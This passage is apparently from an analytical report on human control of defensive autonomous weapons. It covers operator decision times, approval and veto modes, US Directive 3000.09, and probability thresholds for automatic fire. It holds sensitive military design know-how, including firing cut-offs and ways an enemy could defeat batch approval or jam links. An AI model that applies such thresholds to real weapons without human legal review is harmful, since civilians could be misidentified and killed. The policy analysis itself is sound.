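| Attack drone | 10 km | 50 m/s | 200 s |

The crew cannot use all of this time to decide. Suppose, using round numbers for illustration, that the ship's interceptors average 700 m/s, the system takes 10 seconds to form a track and launch, and the captain wants to destroy the missile at least 2 km away. The crew then has about 73 seconds to decide about the slower missile and 17 seconds to decide about the faster one.

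Interceptors sometimes miss, so a captain will also want time for a second shot. If the crew needs 5 seconds to check the first shot and launch again, it must make its first decision about the slower missile within 61 seconds. To leave time for a second shot at the supersonic missile, the first interceptor must leave as soon as the system can launch it, so the crew has no time to decide. If the ship waits for a person to decide, it will therefore lose the chance of a second shot at a fast missile well before it becomes too late to fire at all.

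If a gun depends on its own small radar, its operator has less time than the table suggests. A missile first detected at 5 km arrives in 17 seconds at the lower speed and 6 seconds at the higher. Connecting the gun to the ship's main radar would give the operator back most of the lost time.

A live decision is impossible against the grenade. People need about a quarter of a second just to press a button when a light comes on, and the weapon needs part of the 0.4 seconds to aim and fire. An anti-tank missile fired from 2.5 km at the same speed takes 10 seconds to arrive, which might be long enough for a veto. The software could measure the distance and let the crew veto whenever there is time. This would help least in a town, where attackers usually fire from close by and the crew has the most reason to want a veto.

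The drone leaves much more time. In 200 seconds an officer can look at it through a camera, check the flight schedule and telephone a neighbouring base. But detection at 10 km is optimistic for a small drone, which reflects little radar energy. If the radar picks it up at 2 km, only 40 seconds remain. An interceptor drone is usually cheaper than a missile, but it is slower, which also reduces the time for a decision. At 70 m/s, it takes 43 seconds to meet the attacker 3 km out. Even with detection at 10 km, that leaves 87 seconds for the decision after allowing 10 seconds for launch.

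### When many threats arrive together

Suppose twenty of these drones appear at once, 10 km away, and one operator needs 15 seconds to decide about each. All twenty decisions would take 300 seconds, but the drones arrive in 200, which leaves time for only thirteen. The realistic number is lower because the interceptors also need time to launch and reach the drones. If the crew has to stop each drone at least 1 km away, using the same fast interceptors and launch time as the ship, the operator can make only eleven decisions in time.

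Large raids are common. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Russia's air campaign against Ukrainian cities used about 5,300 Shahed-type attack drones in October 2025, an average of around 170 a day, although no single battery faces all of them. For one crew, the rate of arrival matters more than the total. An operator who needs 15 seconds per drone can keep up throughout a raid if one arrives every 20 seconds, but if one arrives every 10 seconds, the backlog grows by two drones a minute.

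If the operator has time for only thirteen decisions and twenty drones are approaching, seven drones get through in approval mode because nobody has authorised a shot at them, while in veto mode the weapon fires at seven tracks that nobody has examined. If one of the twenty tracks is a light aircraft and the operator checks them in random order, there is a 35% chance that nobody examines it before the weapon fires. The chance is higher if the weapon fires as early as it can. An operator who starts with the tracks whose identity is most uncertain will do better, so the display should rank tracks by that uncertainty as well as by distance.

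These results depend heavily on the assumed 15 seconds. At 8 seconds per decision, one operator could consider all twenty drones before they arrived, as could two operators at 15 seconds each if they divided the tracks without overlap. But a person with 8 seconds can do little more than check that nothing on the screen looks wrong, and may simply agree with the computer. Faster decisions help with a raid only if the operator still has time to find a reason to refuse. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports a related concern about targeting in general. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not ensure control when AI identifies and recommends targets and so shortens the time to intervene.

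### What the operator does in each mode

Each control mode is a sequence of states that the weapon passes through, and the operator's part in the sequence differs.

| Mode | What the operator sees | What the operator must do | If the operator does nothing | If the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | A track and a recommendation to fire | Authorise that shot | The weapon holds fire | The weapon holds fire |
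| Veto | A track and the time left before firing | Stop the shot if it is wrong | The weapon fires | The weapon fires, unless the designer adds a check on the link |
| Advance authorisation | Limits to set beforehand, and perhaps a report afterwards | Choose the target class, area and period | The weapon fires at whatever matches | The weapon carries on until the period ends |

In approval mode, the designer has to decide how long an approval lasts. An operator may approve a shot at a fast inbound track that then slows down and turns away. If the approval still stands, the weapon may fire at something that no longer looks like what the operator approved. An approval is safer if it applies to a single track and lapses after a few seconds or when the track changes course sharply. However, a missile's evasive turns could also make the approval lapse, so the software has to distinguish a weaving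 attacker from an aircraft that is leaving.

The main choice in veto mode is the length of the veto window. If a weapon fires as soon as it identifies a threat, the operator has no real veto, even if the console has a veto button. Waiting until the last useful moment gives the operator the longest window but loses the chance of a second shot. For the slower missile in the example, the software could wait for up to 61 seconds and still leave time for two shots. For the supersonic missile, each second of delay cuts into the time needed for a second shot. The window should therefore depend on the measured speed and distance of each track. A fixed window of, say, 10 seconds would be needlessly short for the slower missile and would jeopardise the second shot against the supersonic one.

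Some consoles could blur approval and veto modes. If a screen prompts the operator to approve a shot, but the weapon fires without approval when the countdown reaches zero, the weapon is in veto mode, however the button is labelled. An operator who misunderstands this may do nothing, thinking that this refuses the shot, and the weapon will fire.

A weapon in veto mode can guard against a broken link by requiring a regular signal from the operator's console. If the signal stops, the weapon switches to approval mode and so holds fire. This has little drawback on a ship, where a short cable connects the console to the gun and an enemy cannot easily interrupt it. A launcher 20 km from its control centre may depend on a radio link, and an enemy who jams that link would disable the defence. A designer could instead let the launcher keep firing for a few minutes at a narrow class of targets, such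 as fast objects falling towards the defended site. Because no supervisor can intervene during that time, this is advance authorisation, and a commander should approve it as such before the link fails.

The main attraction of advance authorisation is that it needs no time when the threat appears, because the commander has done the checking beforehand. But the weapon is normally silent in this mode, so the people responsible may not notice that something has gone wrong until it reports a shot.

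### Modes and orders in existing systems

The Phalanx gun has both an automatic and a manual anti-air mode. In automatic mode it searches for, tracks, evaluates and fires at targets by itself, but the operator can veto firing by ordering it to hold fire. In manual mode it also searches for, tracks and evaluates targets, but then shows a recommendation and waits for the operator to approve firing by pressing the fire button.

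Aegis, the US Navy's combat system for cruisers and destroyers, links a large radar to missile launchers and offers finer choices about when a person must act. Public accounts describe four settings, called manual, semi-automatic, Auto SM and Auto-Special. The first three automate progressively more of the work but still require a person to act before a launch. In Auto-Special, the ship launches at any track that meets conditions the crew has entered, unless someone intervenes. The crew can limit these conditions to fast, low tracks approaching from a particular direction, so that a launch at anything else still requires a person's approval. The mode can therefore vary by type of track, and the same ship can be in veto mode for missiles and approval mode for aircraft at the same time.

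Patriot crews can make a similar separation by using the automatic mode for ballistic missiles and the semi-automatic mode for aircraft. This makes sense because a falling ballistic missile leaves less time to respond than most aircraft do, and it cannot be a civilian aircraft. But the separation depends on the computer classifying the track correctly. If the computer misclassifies an aircraft as a missile, the system will apply the automatic mode to it, and the people on board will lose the protection of an approval step.

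Air defence commanders also issue weapons control orders, which limit what crews may fire at. Under "weapons hold", crews may fire only in self-defence or on a specific order. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at targets they have positively identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", they may fire at anything they have not positively identified as friendly. These orders are set separately from the control modes, so a battery can be under weapons tight and in automatic mode. Its software then has to identify targets as hostile, which a person would otherwise do.

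The orders also determine whether an unidentified track counts as a target, which it does under weapons free but not under weapons tight. Combining weapons free with automatic fire removes both the requirement to establish that a track is hostile and the person who might notice that it is not. The order does not suspend the legal duty to verify targets, so this combination is defensible only where the commander has good reason to believe that no civilian aircraft can be present.

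A weapon under "weapons hold" can still fire in self-defence. A designer who automates this exception should limit it to missiles heading for the battery itself, or the weapon may fire when the order was meant to prevent it. Over a poor radio link, crews could also confuse "weapons hold" with "hold fire", an emergency order to stop an engagement already under way, so the console should display the order in force.

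### US Directive 3000.09

The main US policy on these choices is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023). It requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each shot. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, but paragraph 1.2.d exempts several categories of weapon, including most of the defensive weapons described so far.

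The main defensive exemption requires that an operator supervise the weapon and that the weapon select and engage only "materiel targets", meaning equipment. The weapon must be for local defence against attempted "time-critical or saturation attacks". It may defend an installation with personnel or a platform with personnel on board, such as a ship or a tank. It may also be networked and stand some distance from the installation it defends. A separate exemption covers weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, whether or not the attacks are time-critical or saturation attacks.

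The exemption removes only the senior review. A defensive gun still needs a legal review, realistic testing and trained operators. Its interface must clearly show which actions are the operator's and which are the system's. A misleading approve button would not meet this requirement. If the weapon cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, it must end the engagement or get input from the operator. There is rarely time to get input when the target is a supersonic missile, so in practice the weapon has to end the engagement.

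The directive does not define "time-critical" in seconds. The missile and the grenade clearly qualify, and twenty drones at once are a saturation attack. A single slow drone with more than three minutes to fly is much harder to count as either. Combatant commanders must not use a weapon outside the exempt purposes without specific approval, so a crew that leaves a base's guns in automatic mode for every lone drone may exceed the exemption. A designer could make automatic mode available only when the time remaining or the number of tracks meets a set condition.

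It is also unclear how the supervision requirement applies to the grenade. The directive defines an operator-supervised weapon as one whose operators can intervene and end engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". No operator can stop a vehicle's protection system in 0.4 seconds, so the system meets the definition only if one mistaken shot is acceptable damage and the operator can switch the system off before it fires too many more. That damage may be acceptable on an empty road and unacceptable in a crowded street.

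The word "materiel" also doesn't settle whether the exemption covers targets with people inside. The directive takes the term from the department's dictionary, which uses it for military equipment in general. A crewed bomber would appear to count, even though shooting it down kills the crew. The exemption therefore excludes a sentry gun that fires at people, but it may cover automatic fire at crewed aircraft.

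The 2012 version of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* contained an explicit rule for lost links. Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, were not to select new ones if communications failed. The 2023 version replaces this rule with a general duty to minimise the probability and consequences of failures, including those caused by degraded communications. It explains that this means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission, not avoiding all risk "by never engaging targets". This takes into account the harm that a missed engagement can cause, but it also leaves the designer to decide what the weapon does by default when the link is lost.

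Human Rights Watch (2023) credited the 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 with adding design constraints and review requirements, but objected that key terms remained ambiguous and that some weapons could still receive waivers from senior review. The deputy secretary of defence can grant a waiver for urgent military need, but this makes little difference to a gun that is already exempt from the review. The ambiguity is more important because a developer can avoid the review by classifying a weapon's use as local defence.

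The 2023 text may no longer be the latest. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed it as the most recent update. According to CSIS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June, NSPM-11, ordered the department to issue a new version within 90 days and to review it every year. In July, Just Security, a law and policy forum, described the update as pending. The deadline fell on 3 September, and it is unclear whether the department has issued the new version. A designer should check for one before relying on any of the paragraphs above.

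CSIS wants the new version to cover both weapons and the software that assigns targets to them. This would matter in a large raid, where a central computer may match each drone to a launcher. An operator who approves a shot at the launcher may only be confirming an assignment the software made as part of its plan for the whole raid. Just Security prefers a smaller revision to a complete overhaul, and points out that people routinely confuse "semi-autonomous" systems (approval mode, in the terms used here) with "operator-supervised" ones (veto mode).

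Congress may also write parts of the policy into law. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a defence bill that would require human judgement, without specifying what it should consist of, and would require the department to report incidents involving autonomous weapons. The department also wants to field counter-drone weapons faster. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports on a November memo intended to reform the lengthy approval processes for buying and fielding them. Faster procurement leaves less time to find out how long operators take to decide, though it need not weaken human control.

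### Matching the mode to the weapon and its use

The directive applies one broad standard of human judgement and makes exceptions to its review process. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, propose exceptions to the level of control itself. They argue that a single rule for every weapon will be either too loose for a weapon hunting targets in a city or too strict for one that stops rockets. They adapt five levels of control from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

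1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. Software suggests several targets and a person chooses among them.
3. Software selects a target and a person must approve the attack.
4. Software selects and engages targets while a person supervises and can stop it.
5. Software selects and engages targets under goals set at planning or activation, with no further human involvement.

Level 3 corresponds to approval mode, level 4 to veto mode, and level 5 to advance authorisation without a supervisor. Amoroso and Tamburrini would require level 1 or 2 by default. States could agree internationally on exceptions through "if-then" rules based on the weapon's purpose, where it operates and how it works. Level 3 might be acceptable, for example, against fixed military objectives that people have already identified and mapped. Level 4 might be acceptable for defending sites or vehicles with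 people in them. Amoroso and Tamburrini cite Phalanx, Iron Dome and Germany's MANTIS, a gun system that protects bases from rockets and shells, as examples of such defences. They would rule out level 5.

They want the human to prevent breaches of the law that the machine would otherwise commit, to be someone whom others can hold accountable, and to ensure that a moral agent makes decisions affecting people's lives. These three tasks explain why they accept a veto for some weapons but refuse to remove the person altogether. When the target is an incoming shell, there is little risk of a breach and hardly any need for a moral agent to decide, at least if the debris will fall on empty ground, so a supervisor with a veto can do enough.

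This is the right general approach for defensive weapons, but the exception needs more detail. As worded, it would allow a sentry gun at an occupied outpost to fire at people subject only to a veto, because the gun defends a site with people in it. All the examples are weapons that fire at objects, and the exception should be expressly limited to such weapons, as the US exemption is. The exception also leaves out some unoccupied sites worth defending, such as a power station that keeps a hospital running. The people who depend on it may need a fast defence as much as a ship's crew does.

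A protection system on a tank qualifies for level 4 because it defends an occupied vehicle, but the crew cannot stop any individual shot at a grenade in 0.4 seconds. If supervision means being able to stop a shot in progress, the system is at level 5 and the proposal forbids it. If supervision means being able to switch the system off between shots, the proposal allows it, but levels 4 and 5 then differ much less. The second reading is more sensible, because forbidding the system would leave the crew defenceless against a weapon that is always a lawful target. But it would be more accurate to call this a narrow case of advance authorisation than a veto.

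Under Amoroso and Tamburrini's proposal, the purpose of counter-drone systems, defending an occupied base, points towards level 4. But they also treat learned decision-making, loitering and swarming as compelling reasons for more human control, because these make a weapon harder to predict. These considerations conflict for a gun that uses machine learning to recognise drones. The crew can resolve the conflict by choosing approval when there is enough time, as there is with a lone drone but not during a raid, at least if the crew has to approve each shot separately.

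In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) take nearly the opposite view of level 5. They argue that the usual idea of meaningful human control assumes machines with little autonomy and a commander who manages every action. They propose that the commander instead state an intent and set constraints beforehand, as many Western armed forces do with human subordinates under mission command. This resembles advance authorisation and suits a captain who has hours to plan for a fight that lasts seconds.

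The comparison with subordinates is weaker for a gun. Mission command relies on people who understand the purpose of an order and can depart from its details when circumstances change. A gun that checks speed and heading applies the commander's constraints but cannot take the order's purpose into account, so it cannot make up for anything the commander forgot to specify. Hepworth and colleagues judge that several principles of mission command apply to machines only in some contexts. They also list monitoring as a function of mission command, alongside setting intent, roles and constraints, so their model offers little support for arming a weapon and leaving it unmonitored.

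### Whether speed rules out approval

The common argument for automatic fire, that modern threats leave no time for a person to approve a shot, holds for the grenade. It also holds for the supersonic missile if the ship needs a second shot, and nearly holds otherwise, since 17 seconds is little time to identify a target. For the other threats, whether a person has time to approve a shot depends mostly on what the defender did before the threat appeared.

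Earlier warning can add minutes to the time available, but only if the radar is much higher. Raising the ship's antenna from 20 m to 30 m extends the detection distance to about 32 km and gains 5 seconds against the supersonic missile. A radar on an aircraft at 3,000 m could in principle detect the same missile 235 km away, more than four and a half minutes before it arrives. But someone has to keep an aircraft in the air at all hours, and the ship depends on a data link that the enemy may jam. The law probably does not require a navy to buy such an aircraft. But if one is available, Schmitt and Thurnher's reading of the duty to verify would require the crew to use its data, and a commander who ignored it could not plead lack of time.

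In a layered defence, long-range missiles engage first, in approval mode, and an automatic gun engages whatever gets past them. By then an officer may have studied the track for a minute or more. This helps with distinction only if the officer's conclusion reaches the gun. If someone has marked a track as a friendly helicopter, the mark must block the gun as well as the missiles, so tracks must be matched correctly between the two systems. Extra layers are expensive, and a tank in a street has few.

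Batch approval helps more with large numbers of targets than with fast ones. An operator who spends 30 seconds on a formation of twenty drones and approves them together uses much less than the 200 seconds available. Like the CCW characterisation, the US directive distinguishes a specific group of targets from a class, so a weapon limited to a group that an operator has selected remains semi-autonomous. The software should therefore freeze the list of approved tracks so that the approval does not extend to aircraft that join the formation later.

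If an operator has thirty seconds to judge twenty drones individually, each gets only a second and a half, which is a poor check. The check is better when the operator can verify something about the whole group, such as that radar has tracked all twenty from the same enemy launch site. The operator cannot check drones as a group in this way when they arrive separately from several directions, and an enemy who knows about batch approval will probably send them that way.

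The case for automatic fire is strongest when it is confined to incoming munitions. These threats leave the least time to respond, and they are military objectives by nature, so a person approving each shot can usually add little to distinction. This limit gives up some defence against crewed aircraft and slow drones, but those usually leave enough time for approval. The criteria for automatic fire must include more than speed, because an airliner cruises at about 250 m/s, as fast as the grenade in the example, and only its height and path distinguish it from a missile.

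A raid by slow drones does not fit this arrangement well. A single slow drone suits approval because it leaves plenty of time and may be hard to tell from a civilian aircraft or a hobbyist's quadcopter. When many arrive together, the operator runs out of time to check them, and each is still just as hard to identify. A defender who expects such raids near civilians should first add operators, extend detection and use batch approval where the drones fly together. If those measures are not enough, the commander may have to choose between letting some drones through and letting the weapon fire at tracks nobody has checked. Accepting some hits on a hangar will often be right near a busy flight path, but the case for veto mode is much stronger when the raid threatens a crowded barracks and the airspace is closed.

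## Holding fire when the target is uncertain

A commander who lets a weapon fire at tracks nobody has checked depends on its software to recognise a doubtful target and respond sensibly. A factory machine such as a metal press can simply stop when a sensor fails, because the factory loses some production and nobody is hurt, but a defence that stops may let a missile through.

### Fail-safe and fail-operational designs

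Car engineers face a milder version of this problem. According to *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (2021), most definitions of "fail-safe" require a system to enter a defined safe state when it fails, and most treat that state as a condition of the system itself. A few define it instead by whether the vehicle and its occupants are safe. A ship's gun with its firing circuit disconnected is in a safe state by the usual definition, but the ship and its crew are not safe if a missile is approaching.

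*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) cites a related distinction between minimal risk and acceptable risk. When something goes wrong, a self-driving car tries to reach a "minimal risk condition", such as a halt at the roadside, but the remaining risk may still be more than anyone has agreed to accept. Holding fire during an attack can likewise be the least risky option and still leave an unacceptable risk.

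A fail-operational system keeps working after a fault. *Key Safety Design Overview in AI-driven Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) considers fail-safe design insufficient for highly automated cars, because their drivers may not be ready to take over and a robotaxi that stops after a major failure can disrupt traffic. Some engineers use "fail-operational" only for systems that lose no performance, and call those that continue with reduced performance "fail-degraded".

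A fail-operational weapon needs spare radars, power supplies and launchers, which a warship can carry more easily than a tank. A fail-degraded design is cheaper and often suits a defence better. If the camera at a base fails, the gun could still engage fast incoming missiles, which the radar can recognise from their motion, but hold fire on slow tracks that only the camera can identify. Some definitions require a fail-safe system to stay stopped until someone resets it, which could be fatal after a brief power cut during a raid. The gun could instead resume by itself against missiles and wait for a reset before engaging anything else.

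Spare equipment helps with faults, but it may not resolve doubt about a target. Two identical working radars will show the same ambiguous track, so the crew needs a different kind of information or a rule for how much doubt is acceptable.

### The threshold rule

The simplest rule compares two expected costs. Let p be the probability that a track is a real threat, Cw the cost of a false engagement and Cm the cost of a missed one. Firing does harm only if the track is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × Cw. Holding fire does harm only if the track is a threat, so its expected cost is p × Cm. Firing therefore costs less when p × Cm > (1 − p) × Cw, which rearranges to:

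p > Cw / (Cw + Cm)

The table measures both costs in expected deaths.

| Situation | Cw | Cm | Fire only if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The track may be an airliner; a missile would kill 5 people at a small post | 150 | 5 | 0.97 |
| The same, but a second layer of defence stops four missiles in five | 150 | 1 | 0.993 |
| The track may be an airliner; a missile would kill 40 people on a ship | 150 | 40 | 0.79 |
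| The track may be a hobbyist's drone; an attack drone would kill 5 people | 0.1 | 5 | 0.02 |

In the last row, a mistake carries a one-in-ten chance that falling debris kills somebody. The second row shows another benefit of layered defence. A crew with a gun to back up its missiles can be more cautious about firing the missiles.

The rule assumes that every shot hits. This doesn't affect the threshold if the weapon is equally likely to hit a missile and an airliner, because the hit probability multiplies both sides and cancels. But an airliner is easier to hit because it is larger and doesn't dodge, so the true threshold is slightly higher. The rule also treats the choice as final, although a crew with time to wait can shoot later.

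Choosing a firing threshold directly still puts a relative value on lives. A threshold of 0.9 on the probability that a target is valid means counting a false engagement as nine times as bad as a missed one, and a reviewer can check whether anyone intended that ratio.

Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, propose a very similar formula as a way to think about the law. In their formula, an attack is justified when the value of the desired effect times the probability of achieving it exceeds the value of the unintended harm times its probability. The probability of achieving the desired effect is the product of three probabilities: that the attacker has identified the target correctly, that the attack destroys it, and that its destruction brings about the desired effect. When the target is an incoming missile, destroying it is the desired effect, so the third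 probability is close to 1 and the formula reduces to the threshold rule.

On this approach, a more valuable target justifies more uncertainty. An attacker might accept a significant risk of misidentification to disrupt enemy command during a battle, but not to kill one low-ranking fighter. Schmitt and Schauss intend the formula to guide a commander's thinking, and they insist that it should not be applied mechanically, because the value of an attack's effect cannot be expressed mathematically. A weapon that fires by itself has to apply some cut-off mechanically, so their warning is a strong reason for people to set that cut-off for a particular place and time.

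### Why the law does not let the sum decide alone

A threshold of 0.02 permits fire at tracks that are almost 98% likely to be harmless. The same arithmetic applies to people, though mistakes may be easier to tolerate when the target is a plastic drone. Suppose someone walking towards a barracks might be carrying a bomb that would kill fifty people. The threshold for shooting is 1/51, also about 0.02, so a sentry gun that followed the rule would kill people who were almost certainly civilians.

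In *Killing in the Fog of War*, Haque (2012) criticizes what he calls the Balancing Approach, in which the required certainty depends only on the military and humanitarian consequences. He argues that it leaves out the moral differences between killing and letting die, and between killing civilians intentionally and unintentionally. He proposes that, at minimum, a soldier must reasonably believe that a person is a combatant before attacking, and must otherwise hold fire.

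Above that minimum, Haque lets the required certainty vary. In an example that Schmitt and Schauss summarise, a soldier who sees three armed men posing no immediate threat may attack only if reasonably convinced that they are insurgents. If the men seem about to attack a similar number of people, the soldier needs only to be reasonably confident. If they seem about to attack many more people, reasonable belief is enough, but the soldier always needs at least that, however many lives are at stake.

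Others propose a different minimum level of certainty. *Deontological Distinction in War*, a reply to Haque, argues for a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the person is more likely than not to be a combatant. It also argues that giving extra weight above that level to the difference between killing and letting die counts that difference twice. The law professor Geoffrey Corn, whose proposal Schmitt and Schauss describe, would require only reasonable suspicion for enemy soldiers and military equipment in a conventional war. He would require more for normally civilian objects, and still more for civilians who may be taking part in hostilities.

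Schmitt and Schauss reject Haque's scheme because they think it draws too much on ideas from outside the law. But they agree with Haque that speculation can never justify an attack, and they find no one who disputes this. The disagreement is over the minimum certainty an attack should require.

Official standards do not settle how much doubt should stop an attack. The British manual gives a person the benefit of the doubt only when the doubt is "substantial", and adds that this does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops. The US Law of War Manual formerly denied that a legal presumption of civilian status existed. As Schmitt explains in *Handling Uncertainty in the Law of Attack* (Articles of War, 2023), the manual's 2023 revision reversed this and requires commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. The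 manual still allows attacks despite some doubt if commanders act in good faith and take feasible steps to verify the target. Schmitt considers a fixed threshold of certainty an oversimplification.

For automatic fire at anything that may have people on board, a preponderance of the evidence (p above 0.5) looks like the lowest defensible legal minimum. A soldier who shoots on weaker evidence makes one judgement in one situation, but a weapon applies the same rule every time a similar track appears, and most of those shots would hit the wrong target. The designer can require p to exceed both this minimum and the loss threshold, which comes from weighing the expected losses of firing and holding fire. In the airliner example, the loss threshold of 0.97 is the stricter test. The legal minimum is stricter when the defender has a great deal to lose. If a missile could kill 10,000 people in a city,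 the loss threshold for firing at a possible airliner falls below 0.02, but the law still forbids firing at a p that low.

Haque's argument concerns people, so a lower minimum may be reasonable for an uncrewed drone. But the law protects civilian objects too, and a 2% suspicion is hard to distinguish from speculation.

Doubt also creates duties that the sum leaves out. If a track has passed both tests and the crew has forty seconds left, the duty to verify still requires them to make any feasible check that might show the track is civilian. Haque would add that soldiers must either accept the risk to themselves needed to reach the required certainty or hold fire.

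The ICRC prefers targets whose identity is rarely in doubt. It points out that a merchant ship is unlikely to match the sonar signature of an enemy submarine. But a target profile for utility trucks that soldiers have taken over will also match similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians.

### How rare threats distort an alarm

The probability p that a flagged track is hostile can be far lower than the classifier's advertised accuracy. Suppose a radar follows 1,000 tracks, of which one is hostile, and the classifier flags 99% of hostile tracks and 1% of harmless ones. It will almost certainly flag the hostile track, but also about ten of the 999 harmless ones, so the chance that any flagged track is hostile is only about 9%.

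People who ignore the rarity of real threats commit the base-rate fallacy. Erbacher (2022), of the US Army Research Laboratory, discusses the fallacy in computer intrusion detection in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*. Stefan Axelsson warned in 2000 that detectors needed a low rate of false alarms, and Erbacher thinks people still have no clear idea how low. For a weapon, the threshold determines how low the rate must be. To reach 0.97 in this example, the classifier could flag no more than about one in 30,000 harmless tracks.

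The base rate can also change quickly. If half the tracks are hostile, as they might be during a raid, the same flag means a 99% chance of a threat. The commander therefore has to estimate how common hostile tracks are and keep revising that estimate. If nobody lowers it after a raid, the weapon will be much too ready to fire.

A second sensor helps greatly if its mistakes are independent. The table assumes that each sensor is as accurate as the original one.

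| What the weapon requires before flagging a track | Hostile tracks flagged | Chance that a flagged track is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 99% | 9% |
| Two independent sensors agree | 98% | 91% |
| Three independent sensors agree | 97% | 99.9% |
| At least two of three independent sensors agree | 99.97% | 77% |
| Two sensors agree, but the second confirms one false alarm in ten | 98% | 50% |

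Agreement between two independent sensors raises the chance that the target is a real threat from 9% to 91%, which is still too low to risk hitting an airliner to protect the small post. Requiring a third sensor to agree raises the chance far enough, but the weapon then misses three threats in a hundred instead of one. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) describes this trade-off in systems that flag people by matching their attributes. Requiring more matches sharply reduces false alarms. At first the system loses few true detections, but it loses many more once it requires more matches than a real target usually produces. A weapon that requires only two of three sensors to agree misses almost nothing, and it still works if one sensor fails, though less reliably. Such agreement means a 77% chance that the threat is real, which is enough to alert a person but not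 to fire at a possible airliner.

The last row of the table shows how much depends on the sensors' errors being independent. Two radars of the same type may both mistake a large bird for a small drone. A radar and a camera are less likely to make the same mistake, unless fog obscures the camera's view or both classifiers were trained on the same mislabelled data. A designer should therefore measure how often the sensors are wrong together, since this cannot be calculated from their separate error rates alone.

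Civilian objects that resemble the target cause similar trouble. In Articles of War's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), Charles Trumbull imagines a weapon that correctly recognises 99% of enemy armoured vehicles but also mistakes one in ten school buses for an armoured vehicle. If it encounters ten of each, about 9% of its targets will be buses, but with the same recognition rates that share rises to more than 80% if it encounters one armoured vehicle and fifty buses.

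### Letting the classifier decline to answer

A classifier can decline to label a track, which is known as classification with a reject option. In 1970 the engineer C. K. Chow analysed when it should do so. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out a version in which a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and declining carries a smaller penalty, c. The classifier answers "hostile" if the probability that the track is hostile is above 1 − c, answers "harmless" if it is below c, and otherwise declines. If c is 0.2, it declines between 0.2 and 0.8. The probability need not be exact, because 0.88 and 0.96 both lead to "hostile".

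A weapon's two kinds of mistake do different amounts of harm, so its cut-offs for firing and holding fire are not symmetrical. Let Cr be the expected harm from referring a track to a person, including harm from the delay and the person's own mistakes. Firing is better than referring if (1 − p) × Cw is less than Cr, and holding fire is better than referring if p × Cm is less than Cr. In the example of the airliner and the small post, if a referral causes 0.25 expected deaths, the weapon should fire when p is above about 99.8%, hold fire when p is below 5%, and refer everything in between. It therefore refers a track flagged by one sensor (9%) or two (91%), and fires if three sensors agree (99.9%).

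Referring the decision to a human risks more deaths as the threat approaches, so the range of probabilities in which the weapon should do so gets narrower. When Cr reaches about 4.8 deaths, almost as many as a hit would cause, the range has closed and only the threshold of 0.97 remains. The cut-offs should therefore change with the time left. If a designer fixes them for a distant track, the weapon will still refer decisions when it is too late for anyone to help.

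Chow's analysis assumes the probabilities are known. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Giorgio Fumera and colleagues, who found that Chow's rule performs badly when the probability estimates contain significant errors. They proposed a separate cut-off for each class of object, which would let a designer require more certainty for the classes the sensors confuse most.

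### Confidence outside test conditions

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 97% of the tracks it scores at 0.97 are hostile. Both the threshold rule and the reject option depend on calibration. If only 60% of the tracks scored at 0.97 are hostile, the weapon will shoot at many harmless tracks without referring them to anyone.

Engineers can usually calibrate a classifier for conditions like those of its tests, but keeping it calibrated when conditions change is harder. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image-recognition models on satellite and aerial images, with and without simulated cloud, motion blur and sensor noise. On clean images, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 4 percentage points. In moderately heavy cloud, the models were overconfident, and the gap grew to 40 points for those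 trained on satellite or aerial imagery and 24 for those trained on ordinary photographs. In the heaviest cloud, average accuracy fell to 15%.

The results for declining to answer are more worrying for a weapon designer. On clean images, setting aside the least confident tenth of answers improved accuracy on the rest. That gain fell to zero as the images degraded, because the models assigned high confidence to many of their wrong answers. Recalibrating the models on clean images made almost no difference on cloudy ones. One alternative method roughly halved the gap between confidence and accuracy in heavy cloud, but tripled it on clean images.

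The models in these tests do not guide weapons, the cloud was artificial, and Lehmann and colleagues did not retrain the full models for each task, which might have helped. But other work supports the same conclusion. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) found that declining to classify became less useful as the data moved away from the training conditions, both in an artificial problem and with cancer images from different hospitals. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026), a Gemini model's confidence changed only modestly when it was given a third of the usual video frames. A newer model may do better, but a weapon whose sensors briefly detect a drone through a gap between buildings would also have little evidence, and its confidence score may not reflect that.

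Abstaining still has theoretical support. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) reviews results showing that no method can guarantee accuracy under arbitrary changes of conditions if it must always answer, but that guarantees are possible if it can abstain. This fits the experiments if the fault lies in using the model's own confidence to decide when to abstain. The guarantees also require answering less often, which leaves people unprotected if a defence abstains throughout a raid.

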